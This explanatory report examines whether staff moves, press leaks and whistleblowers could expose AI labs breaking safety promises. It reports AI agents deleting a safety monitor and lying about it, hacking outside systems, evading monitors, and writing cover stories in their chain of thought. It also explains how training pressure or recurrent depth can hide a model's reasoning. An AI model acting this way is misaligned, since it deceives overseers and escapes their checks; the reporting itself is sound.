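# Employee mobility, leaks and whistleblowers as informal verification among AI labs

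## What could a lab hide from its rivals, and who would know?

A handful of companies, known in the field as labs, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. All five have made promises about safety, some individually and some jointly, such as testing a model before releasing it or guarding it against theft. Most of the work that would keep or break those promises happens on a lab's own computers, which competitors have no right to inspect.

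Some people who worry that a lab could secretly break a promise take comfort in how badly AI companies keep secrets. Researchers change employers, staff talk to reporters, and occasionally someone files a complaint, so these people argue that word would get out. Whether they are right depends first on who in or around a lab would be in a position to notice.

Here, a *safety commitment* is a lab's stated promise, alone or with rivals, to test, limit, secure or disclose something about its AI systems. *Defection*, a term from game theory, means breaking a commitment while letting others believe it still holds, so a lab that openly drops a promise has not defected. *Formal verification* means that others check compliance through agreed procedures, such as audits, inspections or technical measurements. (Computer scientists also use the phrase for mathematical proofs about software.) *Informal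 verification* means learning about compliance from people who change jobs, press sources and whistleblowers, whom nobody appointed to check it.

A lab can gain by breaking a promise that it wants its rivals to keep. Suppose two labs agree to test every new model for three months before release. If both wait, each scores 3 points commercially, and if both rush, each scores 1. If only one rushes, it takes the customers and scores 4, while the lab that waited scores 0. Whatever the other lab does, a lab scores one point more by rushing (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). But both labs do better if both wait than if both rush, so both have good reason to want the agreement. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

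The numbers are invented, and they leave out the danger, which could also harm the lab that rushes. A lab that takes the danger seriously may keep its word even if nobody is watching. But a company can have "enormous financial incentives to deploy a new model quickly", as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* puts it, even when tests have found unresolved risks. The 4 lasts only until the other lab finds out. That lab can then rush too, and both drop to 1. Verification also matters for honest labs, because a lab that wrongly suspects its rival of cheating has the same reason to rush as one that is right.

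### What the labs have promised one another

All five labs have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document of 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI. President Trump signed the accord with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

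Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of controls and audits that each company promised. First, internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. These controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team makes sure the controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they do. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices.

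Trump called all this "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. According to National Law Review, the text contains no penalties, no federal agency to supervise compliance, no qualifications for auditors and no duty to publish what they find. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single method of testing. The Associated Press noted in WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures. In the same report, Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. His objection fits the scoring above, because the lone rusher still gets 4 points under a voluntary text.

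For rivals, the more important gap is that reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers sends them to other signatories. Unless the companies volunteer more at their meetings, OpenAI would know roughly as much about Anthropic's compliance as someone who follows the news.

The government has since added some machinery. A White House AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October, with 120 days to work out how the government should handle the technology, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. On 3 December its members met the signatories and set dates. CNA (2026) gives them as follows, with SpaceX standing in for xAI, which it now owns:

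| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the promises easier to check, because from January anyone can ask a signatory who its auditor is, but none of them is a deadline for finishing or publishing an audit. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) relayed Semafor's judgment on 4 December that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". As of that report, the accord remained nonbinding.

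Some newer joint projects are at an earlier stage. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that in September the three companies were exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers and investment firms. Such projects are complicated by competition law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, and that regulators were already signalling scepticism about granting one. In November OpenAI's chief scientist went further and proposed common limits on development, but Mint described them as having no first threshold or start date.

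### Where a breach would happen

It is hard to say what would count as breaking the Accord, because two people could look at the same monitoring system and disagree about whether it is "robust". Breaches of narrower commitments are easier to identify, and the number of people who would see one varies widely. The examples below are illustrative, and the sorting is rough because labs divide their work differently.

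| Where | A commitment of this kind | Who would know of a breach | Could outsiders see it unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: size | Stay under an agreed amount of computing | Infrastructure engineers, finance staff, cloud providers | Partly |
| Training: method | Never train a model to tidy up its written reasoning | The few researchers who set up the training | Hardly |
| Testing | Test for a fixed time and for a fixed list of dangers | Evaluation team, release managers, outside testers under contract | Only through what the lab publishes |
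| Internal use | Keep staff off a new model until controls are ready | Everyone who uses it, and those who monitor it | Rarely |
| Public release | Withhold a model, or publish a safety report with it | Product staff, then everyone | Yes |
| Security | Protect the model's files from theft | Security staff, contractors who test the defences | Rarely, before a theft |
| Safety resources | Give safety research a set share of computing | Safety researchers, those who allot the computing, executives | Hardly |

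The size of a training run is the hardest thing about it to hide. A very large run occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and somebody has to build the data centre, supply the power and pay for it. Outsiders can learn a data centre's capacity from satellite images and planning permits, but not how it is used, because a building full of chips training one enormous model looks much the same from above as one answering customers' questions. A cloud provider knows more, since it can see how many chips a customer is using and for how long. Fewer outsiders have that information about labs that run their own data centres.

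Some changes to a lab's training methods could be hard to detect. Many models now write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer, and staff or software can monitor it for signs of trouble. If a lab penalised suspicious-looking reasoning during training, the model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving as before. Adding this penalty could take only a few lines in a configuration file, and neither suppliers nor most of the lab's own staff would see anything unusual.

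Outsiders can see a model's release date and whatever testing report the lab chooses to publish, but not when testing began or which tests the lab dropped. External testers also know how many days of access they had, though they may not know what the lab did with the model afterwards.

Internal use of a new model has the most witnesses of any hidden breach, because a lab may give the model to hundreds of employees for its own research. Outsiders mostly learn only what the lab tells them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents (a model that carries out tasks by itself) had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026). A competitor probably could not have found that out alone. Outsiders can find out for themselves when a model acts outside the lab. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed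 incidents in which agents hacked other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times, citing Reuters. The victim may well detect such an intrusion, but may not be able to tell whose agent was responsible.

Informal verification is least needed for public releases, because a rival can open an account and test the product the same day. However, the rival cannot see whether the lab's own tests had already shown that the model had crossed a threshold at which the lab had promised to stop.

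A lab can break a security commitment without the executives who made it knowing. They may sincerely believe that the lab's defences meet the standard while the engineers who maintain them know otherwise. The lab is then failing to comply but not defecting. It becomes a defection if the engineers report the problem and the executives keep claiming that the lab meets the standard.

Safety researchers may be unable to tell whether a lab has kept a promise to give them a share of its computing. They know how much they get and when a request is refused, but they may never see the lab's total. Outsiders can count published papers and departing staff, but those counts are weak evidence of either the researchers' computing or the lab's total.

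Employees can also see evidence of a breach without recognizing it as one. The engineer who launches an oversized training run may never have read the commitment that limits it, and the policy officer who drafted that commitment may have no access to the training logs. For some breaches, then, no one below the top of the company knows both what was promised and what was done, so the number of people who could expose the breach can be much smaller than the number who saw evidence of it.

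### How word would travel

A lab could promise three months of testing and allow only three weeks. An evaluator on its staff would know both the promise and the schedule.

An employee who knows that her lab does less testing than it agreed to might take a job at a rival. She could reveal this without handing over a document or meaning to tell anyone. If a colleague proposes a three-month test plan, for example, she might remark that nobody really does that. Her manager repeats the remark to an executive, who now has a reason to doubt her former lab. He can confront that lab in private, cut his own lab's testing to match, or withdraw from the agreement. Accusing it publicly is awkward, since that would expose his source and might invite a lawsuit over confidential information. So the knowledge tends to stay between the two companies unless another employee changes jobs.

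An employee might also *leak*, which means disclosing internal information without permission, usually to a reporter and usually anonymously. The reporter looks for a second source or a document, asks the lab for comment and publishes if the evidence supports the story. Rivals, legislators, customers and the lab's own staff then learn of it at the same time, and any of them can act on it. But the reporter cannot compel the lab to produce its records, and if the lab denies the story, readers have to weigh an unnamed person's word against a company spokesman's.

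As a *whistleblower*, she would deliberately report the wrongdoing or danger to a body inside the company, a regulator or the public. An internal report goes to a manager, a compliance office or perhaps a board committee of the kind the Accord calls for, who can correct the schedule without anyone outside hearing of it. A regulator with the right powers can demand the testing records and punish the lab for breaking the law, but breaching the Accord is not in itself illegal, and the Accord names no agency to receive her report. Even a successful investigation may stay confidential for months, leaving the rival lab to wait out its own three months without knowing about the breach.

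The usefulness of a leaked fact therefore depends on who hears it. A rival's researchers can learn a lot from a hint without proof, because they know what a normal schedule looks like and can judge whether the story is plausible. Regulators and careful newspapers generally need proof, so a remark good enough to change a competitor's plans may be useless for holding anyone to account. The competitor may not want to hold anyone to account either. If it learns that the other lab tests for three weeks, the easiest response is to do the same and say nothing.

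## What do researchers carry with them when they change labs?

A new hire can tip off a rival only if they knew about the broken promise at their old lab. Many people move between labs. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) described the leading labs as tightly connected and hiring from one small pool of researchers. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Within days John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, announced he was leaving Google for Anthropic. Cat Wu, who ran the product side of Anthropic's coding tool, left on 30 October and announced within a week that she was joining OpenAI, according to Infobae's *Cat Wu, jefa de producto de Claude Code, dejó Anthropic* (2026).

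### How many people move, and where they go

The newest figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported the analysis in August. Earlier, the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to work out how many of a lab's recruits were still there two years later.

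| Lab | SignalFire: recruits still there after two years | Nolan: hires for each person who left | Nolan: yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 (2025) | No figure |

The retention figures are dated. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, Anthropic's 80% refers to people who joined between 2021 and early 2023. The company was new and far smaller then. SignalFire (2026) published another edition in June, but without new retention figures for the labs. Some people are also slow to record on LinkedIn that they have left a job. SignalFire left out xAI because it was too young.

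Zeki's ratio depends on how fast a lab is growing as well as on how many people leave. A lab that doubles its hiring doubles its ratio even if the number of departures stays the same. The growth rates allow a rough correction. If Anthropic began a year with 100 researchers and engineers and grew by 152%, it would gain 152 people. With 22 arrivals for every departure, it would gain 21 people for each one who left, so it would have about 7 departures (152 ÷ 21). The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 21 departures (97 ÷ 4.7). Both numbers are approximate, because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios are for 2025 alone. But the retention figures imply something similar. A lab that keeps 80% of its recruits for two years loses about 11% of them a year, and one that keeps 67% loses about 18%.

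Many people who leave go to a competitor. Of those who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, a total of 60%. Others start companies. Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left in August 2026 with three well-known colleagues to found Discovery Loop. At a startup, their knowledge of Google's safety practices is of little use to the other companies that signed the White House accord.

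Movement between labs is also uneven. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and almost eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. It published only the ratios, so the numbers behind them could be small. But if the pattern has held, many more people at Anthropic can describe OpenAI's habits than people at OpenAI can describe Anthropic's. The lab that keeps its staff best is the hardest to learn about in this way, whether or not it is honest.

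Most recruits seem to come from outside the leading labs. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, ranked the companies the labs hire from. Google came first for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and many of Anthropic's recruits from Google had worked at DeepMind. The rest of both lists were firms such as Meta, Stripe, Microsoft and Amazon. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appeared on the other's list. An engineer hired from Stripe, a payments company, may know nothing about how a rival lab tests its models.

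Zeki's count is also less useful for studying safety commitments because it leaves out managers, executives and non-technical staff, who are the people most likely to know what a lab has promised.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic to Thinking Machines

When John Schulman left OpenAI in August 2024 for Anthropic, a direct competitor, few people could have been better placed to compare OpenAI's promises with its conduct. He had co-founded OpenAI and led its alignment work. He was also an original member of the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI set up that May to advise its board on critical safety decisions, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

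He stayed about six months, then joined Thinking Machines in February 2025. The startup was founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Lilian Weng, who had led safety work at OpenAI and sat on the same committee, also joined. For a while, Thinking Machines may have understood OpenAI's 2024 safety decisions better than Google or Meta did, although a company so new could do little about them.

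That knowledge soon went out of date. OpenAI reorganised the staff who tested its models for catastrophic risks, and in April 2025 it published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how that testing is done. Schulman could still have explained how OpenAI made decisions in mid-2024, but he had no inside knowledge of whether it was following the new rules.

Researchers can also bring knowledge back to a lab they once left. In summer 2026 Weng left Thinking Machines, and Axios relayed a report by The Information that she was rejoining OpenAI. Others may well return to their former labs too, because startups like Thinking Machines cannot offer many employees the cash that Meta, DeepMind and OpenAI can (Fortune, 2026).

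Prominent researchers announce these moves publicly, but outsiders do not know whether Schulman told his colleagues at Anthropic anything about OpenAI.

### What a new hire knows

Suppose the evaluator from the earlier example, whose lab tests for three weeks instead of three months, takes a job at a competitor. She brings her general skills with her, such as designing a test that a model cannot pass by memorising the answers and telling a dangerous result from a fluke. She demonstrates these skills by doing her new job well, so nobody has to take her word for them and she never needs to mention her old employer.

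She also knows particular technical methods, such as a way of filtering training data. Her old lab may regard some of these as trade secrets, commercially valuable information that the law protects because its owner keeps it secret. Even if she brings no documents, she remembers which of ten approaches were a waste of time, and her new colleagues can test her suggestions. Such knowledge becomes more valuable when labs publish less. DeepMind has introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, according to Nolan, so a researcher who leaves may know about a result well before competitors can read it.

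It is even easier for researchers to pass on news of their old lab's progress. They can say in one sentence that a big training run has gone badly or that a model due in spring will slip to autumn, and the lab's next release will show whether they were right. Some people publish such information. Calvin French-Owen, who helped to launch OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, wrote about the company after leaving it in 2025. According to the summary of his account in AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025), the company had no quarterly roadmap, several teams had built their own prototypes of Codex, and the final product went from first line of code to launch in seven weeks.

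French-Owen also wrote about safety, but a rival could not have used what he wrote to check a commitment. He thought that OpenAI took safety more seriously than outsiders might guess, concentrated on practical dangers such as bioweapons, and left most of the work unpublished. His account gives a fair idea of the company's priorities, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI ran a particular test for as long as it had promised. He may never have known, since he spent his time building a coding product.

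This kind of ignorance may be common even among staff who take an interest. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that the company's safety procedures were "very siloed" and added, "I could never really tell what we had promised". Such a person could move to Anthropic, answer every question candidly and still be unable to help colleagues there judge whether OpenAI had kept its promises.

The evaluator who does know about the three-week tests can tell her new colleagues that her old lab cut its testing short, but they cannot check this, because the records are at the old lab. If she recommends a technique, by contrast, they can run it. She also uses her skill every day in her new job, but the job never requires her to mention the shortened tests. And if she ran those tests herself, the story does not reflect well on her.

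People who speak publicly about safety when they leave often describe attitudes rather than breaches. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future smarter-than-human AI, said on leaving in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He too then went to Anthropic. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter about "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Both men had held senior safety posts, so a rival should take their unease seriously, but neither statement identifies a promise that someone could check.

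When OpenAI published its new framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, pointed out that the company had quietly dropped a promise to test versions of its models that had received extra training in risky subjects such as bioengineering. Dropping the promise was not a defection, since the document was public, but most readers would not have noticed the omission. A former insider may be most useful to a new employer for spotting what a rival's safety report leaves out, which requires experience but no secret information.

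### What economists have found

American manufacturers surveyed by the economist Edwin Mansfield for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) said that competitors usually learned of their decisions to develop new products and processes within a year or two. Employees who changed jobs were one source, but so were suppliers, customers and conversations between engineers at different firms. We cannot tell from the survey how much of the leakage came from job moves alone.

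His results suggest that manufacturers could rarely hide for long that they were developing a new product, so a lab would probably also struggle to hide a large decision, such as a giant training run that broke an agreed limit. Skipped tests may be easier to hide, because a testing schedule is much more like a process than a product, and new processes tended to stay secret longer. This is presumably because competitors can buy a product and take it apart. Manufacturers also had an obvious commercial reason to find out what their competitors were developing. A lab has less reason to find out how long a competitor tests, unless it is seriously considering changing its own plans in response.

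In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer used a monthly US government survey to compare how often college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers in different parts of the country. Those in Silicon Valley did so more often than those in computer clusters outside California, but about as often as those in California's other clusters. In other industries, Californians changed employers no more often than people elsewhere.

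The pattern suggests that California's law plays a part, since the state's courts do not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The law cannot be the whole explanation, though, because it applies to every industry and only computing stood out. Frequent moves create more opportunities for news of a breach to spread, but the three economists did not measure what people told their new employers.

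### Where the law lets an employer make people wait

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. California treats nearly all such clauses as void, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there. Courts in England and many other American states enforce clauses they consider reasonable. In Germany, a clause binds the employee only if the employer pays compensation while it lasts.

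Non-competes matter more in London, where DeepMind has its headquarters. According to heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*, based on a Business Insider report, some of DeepMind's British staff could not join a rival for up to a year after leaving, and Google paid them in the meantime. Fortune (2025) listed strict non-competes and very high pay among the ways companies were trying to keep researchers. Zeki's figures show that many people who leave DeepMind still join competitors, but the figures are worldwide totals and don't show how long British staff had to wait.

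A year-long non-compete can make information about testing less useful. Suppose that an evaluator in London learns in January that her lab has cut a test short, resigns at once and waits twelve months before joining a competitor. By then, customers may have been using the model for most of the year, and the lab may already have replaced it. It is too late for her new colleagues to object to the release, but she can still warn them that her old lab once broke its word, which is worth knowing before they sign any agreement with it. During the wait, she also depends on her old employer for her income, which gives her a reason not to annoy it. The non-compete itself does not stop her from talking to a reporter or a regulator, though a confidentiality agreement might.

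Where there is no waiting period, the knowledge is fresher on arrival but starts to age immediately. An engineer who moves in March can describe what her old lab was doing in March. If it starts breaking its promise in April, she knows no more about it than anyone else at her new lab, and her sincere assurance that the old lab keeps its word is now wrong. To stay informed, a competitor would need to keep hiring people from the team that would notice a breach. (How long a breach could run before the right person moved is a separate calculation.)

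### Who leaves, and whether anyone asks

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report discussed in the AI Whistleblower Initiative's newsletter, warned that when inspectors interview a lab's staff, the party under inspection can control who is available and willing to talk. Job moves partly avoid this problem because a lab has less control over who resigns. A competitor may also have months, rather than an afternoon, to question a new hire. If it hires several people from the same team, it can compare their accounts. Colleagues do sometimes move together, as when two of Jumper's fellow protein researchers followed him to Anthropic shortly after he joined.

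But a competitor that listens only to new hires may get too dark a picture of their old lab, because someone who thinks her lab is reckless has more reason to leave than someone who is content. The picture can also be too favorable, because a lab can use stock grants to keep the people who know most from joining a rival. OpenAI's stock-based pay rose more than fivefold in 2024, to $4.4 billion, according to projections that the newsletter relayed from The Information.

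Many of those who do move worked on something unrelated to the labs' safety commitments. Only 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis specialised in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound, the areas where most of those commitments apply. Wu, a senior Anthropic employee, moved to OpenAI in November, but she had managed products, and nothing in her job description suggests she knew how long Anthropic's safety tests ran.

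People who move may also want to move back. Wu had already left Anthropic once, in 2025, for the coding startup Cursor, and returned soon afterwards, according to Mint's *Who is Cat Wu?*. Weng reportedly returned to OpenAI less than two years after leaving it. Because the field has so few top employers, a researcher who tells her new colleagues that her last lab broke its promises may lose the chance to work there again, and her new colleagues may wonder what she will say about them when she leaves.

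A researcher's new employer has its own reasons not to ask about her old lab. Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal code names to draw confidential information out of prospective hires, according to Axios. However that case ends, a cautious company will tell its interviewers not to ask what a candidate's last employer is working on. Asking about skipped safety tests carries much the same risk as asking about unreleased products, because either answer may be confidential. A lab could therefore employ several people who know that a competitor has broken a commitment and never find out, because nobody asked them.

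## What have press leaks revealed, and what did they miss?

A cautious lab may never ask a new hire about her old employer's safety tests, but reporters routinely ask such questions. Their published stories are dated, so outsiders can work out how long a problem lasted and compare the reporting with what the old employer later admitted.

### Computing and testing at OpenAI, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Days later Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had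 never delivered the 20%.

Even a leak this specific left room for argument, because OpenAI had four years to deliver. It could have given the team very little in the first year and made up the difference later, at least until it dissolved the team.

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of GPT-4o, which it had released that May. Employees told the paper that the team testing for catastrophic risks had about a week, and that the company planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient.

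OpenAI had told the White House in 2023 that it would test its models before releasing them, and it did test them. It had never said for how long, so neither story exposed a broken promise. But the two labs in the earlier example agreed on the length of a testing period, and leaks about the length of OpenAI's testing reached newspapers twice within a year. If OpenAI had promised its rivals three months, they would have learned from either story that it was cheating. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to rely on leaks, although the first story came two months after GPT-4o's release.

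### What the Astra leak got right

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Amir Efrati revealed in The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that the company had used an unusual technique to improve the model. A person with knowledge of Astra's development told him that the technique would make Astra and models like it reveal less of their thinking. Efrati added that this was not necessarily a serious problem in Astra itself. People inside OpenAI and elsewhere in the industry worried about what would happen if developers used the technique much more heavily. The blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces the article's main passages.

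The technique, recurrent depth, lets a model do more computation before producing each word. An ordinary language model produces each word by passing text through a stack of processing layers, perhaps a hundred in the largest models. If a problem takes more steps than the stack has layers, the model has to write an intermediate result in its chain of thought, where people can read it, and then pass the text through the layers again.

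A model with recurrent depth can send an intermediate result back through some of its layers without writing any text. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model that runs layers 2 and 3 three times, following the path 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, for eight steps of processing instead of four. The results inside the loop are long lists of numbers that researchers cannot yet read reliably.

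Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered on social media four hours after the story appeared. He blamed "confused reporting" and wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's number of layers, but if GPT-4 had 120, Astra's data would go through at most 240 layers before the model wrote anything down. OpenAI could have reached the same depth by stacking more layers, as labs had done for years without protest. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that, for all anyone knew, Anthropic had just built a model that deep.

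Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, thought The Information might have misunderstood the technique. He argued that repeating layers does not in itself suppress written reasoning, and that a bigger ordinary model would also need less written reasoning.

On Wednesday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was "sprinting on safety priorities", according to Olson's *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*. On Thursday OpenAI released Astra and conceded in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's monitorability had fallen, meaning that its written reasoning, or chain of thought, reveals less of what it is doing and why. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes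 succeeded. OpenAI called the decrease in monitorability "substantial" in the system card, the longer document of test results that accompanies a model, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* noted.

So Efrati's source was right that Astra would be harder to monitor, and apparently right about the technique. Pachocki did not deny that OpenAI had used it, and OpenAI's researchers said they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*).

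OpenAI disputes that recurrent depth made Astra harder to monitor. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that October, said that Astra had become harder to monitor because it was more intelligent, not because its architecture had changed. The company also told Axios that it had not intended the model to write out less of its reasoning (Mills 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that OpenAI used only a little recurrent depth, but argues that monitorability fell further than the trend in earlier models would predict, so something besides intelligence must have contributed. OpenAI could test this by training otherwise identical models with and without recurrent depth. Outsiders cannot run that test, so the leak left them with only a plausible suspicion about the cause.

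### Did OpenAI break a promise?

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who had spotted the dropped testing promise in 2025, wrote that if the story was true, OpenAI "seems to be violating one of the few redlines" in the industry. Kahn noted that Adler posted this before Pachocki's reply.

The line is hard to find in writing. The nearest thing is a 2025 position paper in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including Pachocki, argued that labs should preserve their ability to monitor chains of thought. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) says the paper asked developers to evaluate monitorability and report the results. Its recommendations did not bind the researchers' employers, and OpenAI did both, at least by the day of release. An official code of practice in Europe turns the request into a report to the European Union's AI Office. Because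 that office is a regulator, a rival lab would still depend on what OpenAI chose to publish.

On the public evidence, Astra is a poor example of defection. OpenAI departed from a norm that many safety researchers cared about, but nobody has identified a commitment that it broke, and it did not hide the decline in monitorability after the model was released.

Future leakers may have the same difficulty. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit". Gizmodo observed that the company did not explain how it might define that limit. An employee who saw monitorability fall again would have no number to compare it with.

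### Two days' warning

The public learned about Astra's design two days before the release. By then OpenAI had trained the model, and must have chosen the design before that, probably months earlier. Two days was too little time for a rival to persuade OpenAI to change anything or for a legislator to call a hearing.

OpenAI itself was also about to disclose the drop in monitorability, but it might not have disclosed the technique, which the safety overview does not mention. After the leak, Pachocki promised to share more about Astra's architecture. Within days he also published an essay in which he wrote that monitoring chains of thought was becoming less effective (Fortune, 2026). The leak may have had little to do with the essay, since he had announced in his first reply that he would write about that decline.

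For a few hours, some of the people best able to judge the story thought the situation was much worse than it was. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the news "very bad if true". After Pachocki's clarification, he wrote that the design was less bad than he had assumed. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, said it would be "incredibly stupid" if a false belief about Astra started a race among labs to build models that nobody could monitor.

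Carroll had good reason to worry, since even a mistaken suspicion can push a lab to rush. Pachocki could correct the record quickly, but other labs had only his statement to rely on. *Astra is hard to monitor* also quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who compared the episode to arguing on social media about a public company's finances when nobody has audited its accounts.

The leak may also have helped spread the technique. Several safety experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI complained, without confirming the story, that publishing a lab's technical methods speeds up everyone else. Rivals learned from the same article that OpenAI had weakened a safety norm and gained a better model by doing so.

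### A draft bill and two dozen sources

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic was quietly showing lawmakers in Washington a draft federal AI law. Politico cited three people with knowledge of the effort, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and had obtained the text, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Anthropic confirmed the draft the same day, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported.

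Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. A federal judge would have to agree. The law would also override some state laws on AI, including California's.

In June, Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Critics could call the draft a reversal of that position, but Anthropic could answer that the draft was the strong federal law it had in mind. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but thought it was weaker than a competing House bill.

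Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, was harsher. He objected that an order to halt a model would expire after 45 days, and that the draft seemed designed to stop states from halting models themselves. He also noted that the clause on states' power to halt models was not connected to the part that overrides state law, so states would keep that power under the draft as written. Critics needed the document itself to make such detailed arguments. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the language on state powers, according to Wiblin. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled some things better.

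This leak produced an authentic text, a same-day confirmation and a promised revision. But a company that wants Congress to pass a bill has to show the draft to outsiders, any of whom might leak it, while it never has to show them its training records. The draft's quick exposure is therefore weak evidence that a breach inside the lab would come out as quickly.

The following month, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported leaks from far more people, drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed their employers could safely release the most powerful internal models. In internal tests, these models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some models hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a "cover story" for the monitors. Some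 employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow more security work.

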